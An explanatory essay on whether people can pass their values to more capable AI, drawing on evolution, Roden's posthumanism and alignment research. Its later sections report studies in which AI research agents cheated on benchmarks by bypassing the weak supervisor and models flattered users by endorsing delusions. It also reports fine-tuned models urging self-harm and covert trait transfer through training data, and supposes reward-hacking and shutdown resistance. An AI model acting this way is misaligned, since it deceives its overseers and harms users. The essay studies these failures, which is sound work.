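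Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost 24 years. One independent program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

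The next day, Lean's users certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as experts had earlier stated it, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) gives two reasons to trust a machine's check of another machine's work. Language models work statistically, whereas Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, and an error in one version of the checker is unlikely to occur in another.

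These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but do not explain why. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

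Some of it may be quite unfamiliar. In Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result had used many ideas that people "had toyed with", but that the new proof looked completely different at first glance. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng does not think the result is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

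Nobody understands this proof yet, in the sense of being able to say why its conclusion is true, but two weeks is far too short a time to conclude that nobody can. Mathematicians have already cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, which someone reading at the same pace could finish in a little over five weeks of full-time work. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the proof's methods.

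People have caught up with an AI's mathematical result before. In August, an earlier version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri, an expert at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the result in a more intuitive way and went further, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. He compared Claude to big machines that dig up a treasure, and human mathematicians to archaeologists who dig carefully to learn how it got there.

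This favours Deutsch so far, but shorter proofs will not always exist. Logicians have shown that in any standard system of axioms, some short statements can be proved only by proofs too long for a person to read in a lifetime. Deutsch can reply that a human with unlimited time could still read them. But for people who have to decide this year whether to accept an AI's advice, a limit on time can have the same practical effect as a limit on what they can understand.

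Mathematicians can trust the Riemann proof without understanding it because they understand the statement it proves and Lean can check the steps. Someone who asks an AI for a plan to reform a country's hospitals cannot rely on either, because nobody can define exactly what would make such a plan good, and no program can certify that it is. The AI could explain the plan in ordinary language, but an explanation simple enough to follow might leave out what matters most. People may most need to understand the AI's work in the areas where they care most about the result.

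### Roden's posthuman impasse

Humans would have trouble deciding whether it was good or bad to create a successor too strange to understand. Roden calls this problem the posthuman impasse. Posthumans are the wide descendants that can live outside the human network. People whose technology might produce them have a duty to judge whether the outcome would be good, which he calls accounting, but they could not do this if posthumans were too different from humans. Leaving posthumans out of consideration, which he calls discounting, would be irresponsible because human actions would have produced them.

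Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which trading programs replace conscious people and grind up inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross invented this future, so he can make it clear that it is dreadful. Real posthumans might be harder to judge. Some might have experiences but no sense of being a lasting self, so they could not think of their lives as going well or badly. An ethics based on letting people pursue their own idea of a good life would be of little use in judging them.

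Roden denies that posthumans must be incomprehensible. He rejects the idea of a fixed human essence, and therefore of a permanent limit on what humans can understand. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract of his argument, he also considers Davidson's doubts about whether a wholly alien way of thinking is a coherent idea. He concludes that these doubts show at most that somebody, though not necessarily humans, could interpret posthumans. But human thought already relies on language and tools, so new technology could extend it further. Some beings might also think in both human and posthuman ways and act as interpreters.

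Roden expects that nobody will be able to work out what posthumans are like before they exist, just as people can discover the results of some processes only by letting them run. People could evaluate posthumans once they existed, so anyone who takes the duty to evaluate them seriously has an interest in creating posthumans or becoming one. Roden prefers becoming one, because people who did so might help to shape posthuman life, whereas onlookers could not.

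Roden considers the objection that this is reckless. The precautionary principle requires people who want to do something that might cause great harm to show first that it is safe, and by his own account nobody could show this before posthumans existed. He replies that the strictest version of the principle would forbid almost every decision about technology, including a decision to give up a technology, because the long-term effects are always uncertain. He says a reasonable version requires some evidence of harm before people take precautions, and that evidence won't be available until posthumans are close. He points out that nineteenth-century forecasters could not have foreseen that the logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege would lead to programming languages.

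Roden's reply works against the strictest version, but it does not justify creating posthumans. He accepts that some outcomes could be very bad for humans, and the lack of a more specific warning is little reassurance when nobody could recognise one. People also want to evaluate posthumans mainly to decide whether to create them, and his solution allows that judgement only after they exist. Wanting to evaluate posthumans is not a reason to create them, just as wanting to know whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous is not a reason to eat it.

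Roden allows that humans and posthumans could separate gradually, so a more cautious version of his proposal is possible. People could study the early stages while they were still able to turn back. What they learned would be useful only if the later stages resembled the early ones.

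## What evolution shows about whether values are passed on

The ancestor comparison suggests that humans will fail to pass their values on to a more capable AI, as the single-celled ancestor failed to pass its values on to humans. This assumes the ancestor had values. Whether it did depends on what counts as a value. A good test case is a behaviour of living bacteria that biologists understand almost molecule by molecule.

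### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims towards sugars and away from some harmful chemicals, an ability that biologists call chemotaxis. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a nearly random direction. It cannot steer, but it tumbles less often when the sugar around it is becoming more concentrated. Its runs towards the source therefore last longer than its runs away, and over many runs it drifts towards the food.

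Receptor proteins on the cell's surface bind the sugar. When they bind more of it, the cell makes less of a signal that triggers tumbling. A slower reaction then adds small chemical tags to the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The tags roughly reflect how much sugar there was a few seconds earlier, and the rate of tumbling depends on the difference between that amount and the current one.

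In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that bacteria swim towards certain chemicals even when they gain nothing from them. Mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and normal cells swam towards chemicals that resembled their food but were useless to them.

Saying that the bacterium values sugar could mean several things. The weakest claim is that chemotaxis has a function, meaning that cells have it today because earlier cells that had it left more descendants. A rose's thorns have a function in this sense. A stronger claim is that the behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it reaches the same result from many starting points and despite disturbances. If someone moves the bacterium to another part of the dish, it will head towards the sugar again. A thermostat is also goal-directed in this sense.

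The strongest claim is that the bacterium has a represented preference, which would require a state inside it that stands for an absent outcome and helps it choose between actions. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested for this in rats. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the lever came back, it delivered nothing, but these rats pressed it less than rats that had no reason to connect the pellets with illness. They had never become ill after pressing the lever, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. The known machinery of chemotaxis could not combine information in this way.

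### Whether cells have minds

Some researchers think single cells have a form of cognition. In *The cognitive cell* (2015), Pamela Lyon argued that cognition is a biological function like digestion, and that bacteria have simple forms of sensing, memory, decision-making and communication. On this view, bacteria can have cognition without a brain, just as they digest food without a stomach. Her list also includes the capacity most relevant to values, valence, which means treating some things as attractive and others as harmful.

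The biologist Michael Levin says that cells have goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he compares living things by how far the goals they can pursue extend in space and time. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar near it over the next few minutes, whereas a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after their death. Levin thinks that cells came to pursue larger goals as they joined into bodies. For example, when a salamander loses a leg, its cells rebuild the leg and stop when it is complete.

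Critics such as the philosopher Fred Adams reply that cognition requires concepts, or at least internal states with a meaning, and that a bacterium's chemistry has none. Goal-directed movement is not enough. In 2010 Bartosz Grzybowski's group reported that a droplet of oil could get through a small maze by following a gradient of acidity, and nobody thinks the droplet wanted to get out. Lyon's side can answer that the droplet has nothing at stake, while a cell that cannot find food will starve. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the cell wants food, just as rain being good for an oak doesn't show that the oak prefers rain.

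Much of this dispute is about what "values" means, because both sides agree on what the cell does. If values are whatever an organism approaches or avoids, the single-celled ancestor probably had some. Choanoflagellates, which are closer relatives of the ancestor than *E. coli* is, swim towards oxygen, so the ancestor may well have had a similar ability. If values are represented preferences, there is no evidence that it had any. Under either definition, it had no preference about how its descendants would live, so it could not have failed to get what it wanted from them. People who build AI do have preferences about how it will behave, and they can fail to get what they want.

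### From the ancestor to natural selection

People who use the comparison often fill this gap without noticing. They say that our ancestors' purpose was to reproduce, and that modern people have abandoned their ancestors' values by using contraception. The first step replaces what the ancestor valued with what natural selection favoured. Selection, the process by which some inherited variants leave more copies than others, is not an ancestor and has no intentions that descendants could follow or abandon.

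Selection shaped the ancestor in the same way that it later shaped humans. When Adler's mutants swam towards a sugar they could not digest, they were no more pursuing their own reproduction than a person drinking diet cola is. Neither the ancestor nor humans had inclusive fitness as an aim, so humans did not depart from the ancestor's aims in that respect.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022) that evolution "is not really the sort of entity that can want". He thinks this makes the situation no better, because an AI might similarly conclude that human wishes are too confused to count as clear goals, and would not care much about them even if they were clear. This warning about indifference is reasonable, but people can notice that a system is going wrong and change it while they still control it, which natural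 selection cannot do on purpose.

If we compare AI training with selection instead of with the ancestor, it also matters which of selection's products we look at. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discusses the objection that selection also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do and, unlike humans, don't use contraception. Humans may still be the right species to compare with a capable AI because they can plan and invent, but then we have only one species to draw conclusions from.

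### The argument from what humans want

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious argument about selection that does not depend on the single-celled ancestor. It appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the main steps. In prehistoric times, people who found energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favoured those who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than giving people a desire for calories as such. For a long time, food that tasted sweet usually provided energy too. Then people gained more control over their surroundings and invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

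Soares gave a similar example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A liking for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat well, but after a "technological upgrade" it led them to Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, people enjoy sex, which used to lead to children fairly reliably, but contraception now lets them have sex without having children.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. Developers cannot directly install a desire to help people, so they reward outputs that people approve of. During training, the outputs that please people may also help them. A system with more power over its surroundings might get more approval by drugging people so that they express happiness. Or training may leave it with a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

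Such preferences would also be hard to guess. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, aliens know that human taste evolved to favour fat, sugar and salt. They predict that people will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and they don't think of ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good*, a forum post about this example, reports that the dish does taste good when tried. The aliens would have correctly predicted something people can enjoy, but not what they would usually choose to eat.

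The gap between what an organism pursues and what benefits it is much older than humans, as Adler's bacteria show. But humans, unlike bacteria, can manufacture the useless chemicals they pursue, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater ability to make the problem worse.

Selection never gave humans a desire for inclusive fitness itself because their ancestors had no concept of it. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is a more abstract idea. An animal could feel hunger, lust and love for its children without a theory of evolution.

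Most people who have learned the theory of evolution do not adopt fitness as their goal. Soares asks whether you would agree to die now if something else would use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would, though an agent that cared only about its genes would readily accept. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon. He thinks most parents would still love them.

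### Whether selection had a target

The psychology writer Kaj Sotala disputes the first step, that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter. Of the copies of one gene, 60% are a light version and 40% are a dark version. He lets all the moths with two light copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies.

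| | Light version | Dark version |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the start | 120 | 80 |
| Copies passed on, at 100 per breeding moth | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies passed on for each copy at the start) | 45 | 32.5 |
| Share of the next generation | 67.5% | 32.5% |

The breeder wanted light moths, and the light version's higher fitness measures how strongly the breeding favoured them. It would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit moths. Sotala argues that the same is true if birds do the selecting. Dark moths had higher fitness when factory soot gave them better camouflage, and light moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

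*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can be used to measure how intense selection is. The basic theory of evolution therefore doesn't need the word "fitness".

Sotala infers that evolution had no single target that humans could have missed. AI developers, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training. He thinks that if the comparison with evolution holds, it is weak evidence that an AI will keep pursuing what its developers rewarded.

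A commenter on Sotala's post replied that a changing target can be redescribed as a constant one. For example, an animal that moves between climates is selected for a single rule, which is to grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Inclusive fitness is a huge collection of such rules. The commenter also thought that a constant target would not solve the problem, because selection favours any trait that looks the same as the intended one in the conditions where selection happens. Training an AI on human values would then produce the simplest way of matching those values on the training examples.

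The logic of this reply seems right to me, though it leaves open how large the mismatch would be. Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that an AI's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects a strong version, that human history shows an AI will go catastrophically wrong by default. Another commenter replied that the argument had only ever required the weak version.

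### Whether humans turned away from reproduction

The next dispute is over how far human behaviour has moved from what selection favoured. Sotala doubts that contraception was much of a change from earlier behaviour, since people limited the size of their families long before modern methods, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden to them, while farmers tend to have large ones because they can put children to work. On his account, selection gave people several desires about sex and children and a tendency to weigh them against other things, which people still do today.

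Jacob Cannell makes a bolder claim in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He scores each species by how many copies of its genes exist, with extinction as zero and a typical great ape as one. Humans score more than 10,000. If growing intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that died out. He concedes that if this had happened to humans, nobody would be here to discuss it, which makes human survival weaker evidence than it looks. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence, since there is no sign that any other species became intelligent enough to run this risk.

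Cannell's critics say he uses the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species prospers. One commenter imagines a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others while making every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. By this standard, people who could have more children but choose not to are doing badly, however many humans there are. Cannell replies that his argument needs only a measure by which humans are not a failure.

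Both measures describe something real, but neither settles what people should expect from AI. Cannell's standard is very lenient because it counts anything well short of extinction as some success, and most people want more from AI. The critics' standard is so strict that almost no animal would meet it. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a later forum post, sensibly observed that humans have far more babies than they would by chance and far fewer than they could.

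Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about inclusive fitness, the future would not be particularly good. People love their children, but they could keep loving them even if having children no longer had any of the effects that selection favoured. An AI might similarly keep some attachment that began as concern for people but no longer did them any good.

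How alarming this is depends partly on how drives turn into actions. One of Sotala's commenters points out that a drive such as curiosity or the fear of death does not specify any particular behaviour. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people with the same drives eliminated smallpox. An observer watching only their behaviour might have thought that a new motive had appeared. Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the motive and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. That is fair for smallpox, but the same drives also led to nuclear weapons, and people can be harmed by the results of a motive they understand.

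### Whether training resembles selection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the underlying comparison between evolution and training. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. Humans seem to offer a precedent, because they went from stone tools to Moon landings in very little evolutionary time.

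Pope explains that leap by the difference between selection and learning within a lifetime. An animal's brain learns constantly, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies, and selection changes the genes only slightly each generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Humans began passing on some of that learning through culture. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000, Pope estimates that it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, so he sees no way for an AI to make a similar leap by starting to keep what was being lost.

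Pope argues that comparing foragers with city dwellers cannot show how one trained AI system will behave in new conditions, because the two groups are like two systems trained on different data. Genes supply a brain that learns from rewards and from its mistaken predictions, and a modern child's brain learns from modern surroundings, including ice cream. He therefore rejects the common description of modern humans as trained on the ancestral savanna and then released into a world of supermarkets.

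He says a developer could repeat evolution's result only by building a learning system whose own rewards did not refer to human values, giving it billions of times more computing power than the process supervising it, and leaving it alone. He compares this to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers could learn little from the explosions.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. By that standard, people would have to give up most arguments from past cases. Bartha's test is to ask what connects cause and effect. Sudden progress in humans may well have depended on culture preserving knowledge that used to be lost when people died. If so, Pope has a strong objection to inferring that AI will also progress suddenly. The argument about values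 depends on a different connection. Selection acts on what organisms do, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Training also acts largely on what a system does, so this part of the comparison still holds.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, has revised the comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he noted that engineers did not build flying machines by breeding generations of them, and he expected people to design the learning method behind AGI themselves. In his version, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained system corresponds to an adult's thoughts and actions.

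Language models fit this only partly. People wrote the learning method, but training produced the billions of numbers that determine a model's behavior, and nobody knows what most of them do. So an automatic process still does much of the design, as in evolution.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, an aversion to injury, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives. She tests them in Africa, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, her humans are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. They still have the drives she designed, but hardly anyone pursues inclusive fitness to the point of bidding their life savings for the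 chance to be a sperm donor.

Pope's distinction between selection and learning does not refute the story of Ev, because Ev designs a learner. Her humans surprise her because they keep learning, which gives them choices she never considered when she picked their drives. The comparison is therefore stronger for an AI that keeps learning and inventing without supervision than for a model that stays fixed after training. Byrnes also acknowledges an important difference between Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, and developers, who can watch their systems, test them and intervene. He is mostly pessimistic about whether developers could keep up with a system that constantly produced new ideas, but the story of Ev cannot support that judgement about AI by itself.

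### Replies to the 2025 book

Two forum posts written after the book relate the argument to current AI systems. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* first argues that people now have direct evidence of how trained AI systems behave, which should outweigh any broad analogy, just as evidence about a particular war outweighs what is typical of wars in general. It later distinguishes between a gene as a stretch of DNA and a gene as a unit of heredity. Only the second matters for fitness, since an animal could easily fill its cells with extra copies of its DNA without having any more offspring. The post therefore rejects the claim that humans care about passing on their traits but not their genes, since for evolution these are the same thing.

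It also argues that instilling a goal is much harder through natural selection than through AI training. Genes shape a brain that then learns in unpredictable surroundings, and there may be no way for them to ensure that the adult will care about something as abstract as fitness. Training, by contrast, adjusts the working system directly. Selection's failure to instil one abstract goal is therefore weak evidence that AI developers will fail too.

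*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's numbers a little at a time to improve its results, is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, because people choose the conditions and what to reward. A language model can also learn the idea of what humans want from a companion and describe it in detail, whereas no dog's genome contains that idea.

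This answers the part of Yudkowsky's explanation that relies on fitness being too abstract for an evolving animal to represent. It doesn't answer the rest, since a model may understand what people want without being motivated by it. The post acknowledges this and gives an example. Developers train models to respond carefully to people in distress, and also to be pleasant to use. Most commonly, models fail by endorsing a user's delusions instead of gently questioning them. This is already a small-scale case of a model winning approval without helping, and it doesn't require the system to have any unusual power.

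*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only a modest conclusion from evolution: a process that selects for something can produce a being with other goals. One of its commenters adds that the underlying argument does not need evolution, because you can't tell from a complex system's good training score how it got that score or what it will do elsewhere. Human evolution is a clear example of the problem, but we can't use it to estimate how often the problem will occur in AI or how bad it will be. Experiments on AI systems are better evidence on both questions.

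### What persisted from cell to human

Some features of the single-celled ancestor have lasted more than 600 million years. If these features count as values, the ancestor passed on more than the comparison suggests.

| Feature | In the single-celled ancestor | In humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | The cell took in food, repaired damage and kept its chemistry stable | Cells still do this, and most people also want to stay alive, though some risk or give up their lives for others |
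| Reproduction | The cell divided | Cells still divide, and many people want children, though others do not |
| Approach and avoidance | The cell probably moved towards some chemicals and away from others | People seek food and avoid harm, using nervous systems that the ancestor lacked |

The entries for humans include both biological functions and represented preferences. A skin cell repairs its DNA whether or not the person wants to live, so this self-maintenance has continued as a function. A person's wish to live is a represented preference, and other preferences can outweigh it. Levin would see more continuity, since in his view the goals of cells grew into the goals of bodies. Even so, a salamander's cells can rebuild a leg without the salamander having any preference about it.

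More specific likings can evolve separately or be lost, so they are a poor guide to inheritance. Humans and *E. coli* are both drawn to sugar, but they detect it with unrelated receptors that evolved separately. Cats descend from mammals that could taste sweetness and "valued" sugar in the weak sense, but cats can't taste it and are indifferent to it because one of the genes for the receptor no longer works.

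Self-maintenance and reproduction persisted for a different reason. Any line of descent that lost either one died out, so every surviving line has both. This would be true whatever the ancestor had been like, and it is equally true of bacteria, oak trees and the transmissible cancer of dogs. The persistence of these traits is therefore not evidence that the ancestor could reliably pass on anything it valued.

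Even if maintaining and copying oneself count as shared values, they would be little comfort to people thinking about a successor. An AI that did both would share these values with humans as much as humans share them with their single-celled ancestor. It could do so without caring about friendship, fairness or anyone's suffering. People worried about AI count an AI that resists being switched off and makes copies of itself among the things they most want to prevent.

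## Whether a less capable maker can pass its values to a more capable AI

People who build AI have wishes about what it will be like and ways to act on them, whereas the single-celled ancestor had neither for its descendants. They choose what a model learns from, write down the values they want it to have, test how it behaves, and can retrain or withdraw it if they dislike what they find.

Humans can try to train their values into an AI, while a single-celled ancestor could not try to shape its descendants. This is the largest difference between the two cases, but it does not show that the AI will end up with the values its trainers intended, particularly when it is more capable than they are.

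### How developers train values into a model

A language model is first trained to predict what people wrote, which teaches it to imitate how they reason, console, flatter and cheat. This training does not give it settled values. It can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well, depending on how the text begins.

Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are good answers people have written to sample requests, so that it learns to produce similar ones. Next, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Nobody can rate millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings.

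In constitutional AI, a later method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles and have a model judge answers against it. The model's judgements replace many of the human ratings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method still begins with a round of human feedback.

All these methods work best when somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A publisher who reads no Finnish can tell whether a translation from Finnish reads well, but not whether it is faithful. If she pays for what she can judge, she will get readable translations that may not be faithful. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human rater could reliably check for honesty or safety. A written principle such as "be honest" doesn't remove the difficulty, because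 whoever applies it to an answer must still be able to spot a lie.

### Small models as supervisors of large ones

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI could not study people supervising a superhuman system, so they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and then trained the large model on those answers, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

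Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*student* − *supervisor*) / (*ceiling* − *supervisor*)

Here *supervisor* is the small model's score, *student* is the score of the large model that learned from it, and *ceiling* is the score of the large model that learned from correct answers. If the small model gets 60% of questions right, the student score is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A large model that copied the small model's answers, including the errors, would have a PGR of 0.

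When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining and uses the teacher's answers mainly to identify the task.

The researchers raised the figure to nearly 80% by adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, so that it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. This helps only if GPT-4 is right where it disagrees with the teacher. That is a reasonable assumption in a grammar exercise, but many people fear a model that confidently overrules its supervisor about values.

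Results were particularly poor on the task closest to human values, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. No method worked consistently across settings, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale badly to superhuman models.

They also thought their experiment was easier than the real problem in two ways. First, the large models had already read human-level answers to tasks like these, whereas a superhuman model might have knowledge that appears in no human text. Second, a future model will know very well how humans answer questions, so it could easily learn to predict a human rater's answers, mistakes included, instead of the truth. GPT-4 had less reason to know what mistakes a small model makes.

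Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's performance, which depend on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. A student that trains too long on the supervisor's answers also starts to learn their errors.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI systems search for better methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). They tested the methods on two small open models, using the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies' best method also scored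 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming.

The gains did not carry over to a large commercial model. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, which bypassed the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

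A score of 0.97 does not show that the problem is nearly solved, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct answers. Nobody will have the correct answers for a system whose work people cannot judge. The score also measures whether a model can tell which answer people prefer, and a model can know that without acting on it.

In another experiment, which tested behaviour more directly, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to design training that would correct faults such as deception and flattery. It tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety scores and a perfect score. Anthropic's full procedure, used for the released Opus 4.8,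 closed 72%.

A weaker AI can improve the measured behaviour of a stronger one by nearly as much as Anthropic's own staff and methods did. But the two models are fairly close in ability, and the tests covered known faults for which researchers had already written benchmarks. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. In the wider project, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the AIs' research work.

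### Traits that pass without anyone intending it

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and this can pass on more than the text appears to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
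2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images, including for preferences about faces. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom writes ordinary text instead of numbers. Researchers filter that text before the student learns from it.

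Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. At the most favourable setting, training raised the share of one model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 12.9% when the team removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example. The effect vanished when they adjusted all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and takes less computation.

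In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning in a small model after adjusting all its parameters. They also tested how similar the teacher and student need to be, comparing the students in each pairing with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students that named the animal more readily than every control | Median increase among those students |
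|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Unrelated models can therefore pass on a preference in this way, but the effect is far stronger between copies of the same model. This is closer to heredity than anything that passes from people to AI, because the offspring resembles one particular parent. So an AI that trains its successor could pass on quirks in a way that humans cannot pass on their values, and a person reading the training data would not see them.

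Experiments so far have mostly tested harmless preferences in small models, and nobody has shown a whole set of values passing in this way. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be simple. In some models, new lists that only matched roughly how often the teacher used each number still passed on 40–92% of the effect. A developer who knew to look for such patterns could perhaps remove them.

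### Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

A second discovery of 2025 concerns how a model's values are connected. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on examples of code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

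Other groups have since produced the effect with bad advice in many fields, and even with data in which each example looks harmless on its own. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Training on answers written by people can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused it to a lesser degree, so some of the damage may come from new training overwriting the old. Domingues and colleagues saw almost no such damage when they trained models on good answers to the same prompts they had earlier paired with bad answers,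 so ordinary further training does not always cause it.

Damaged models can also go wrong in different ways. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in what they did wrong. A developer who watches only the overall rate could miss a change from flattery to deception.

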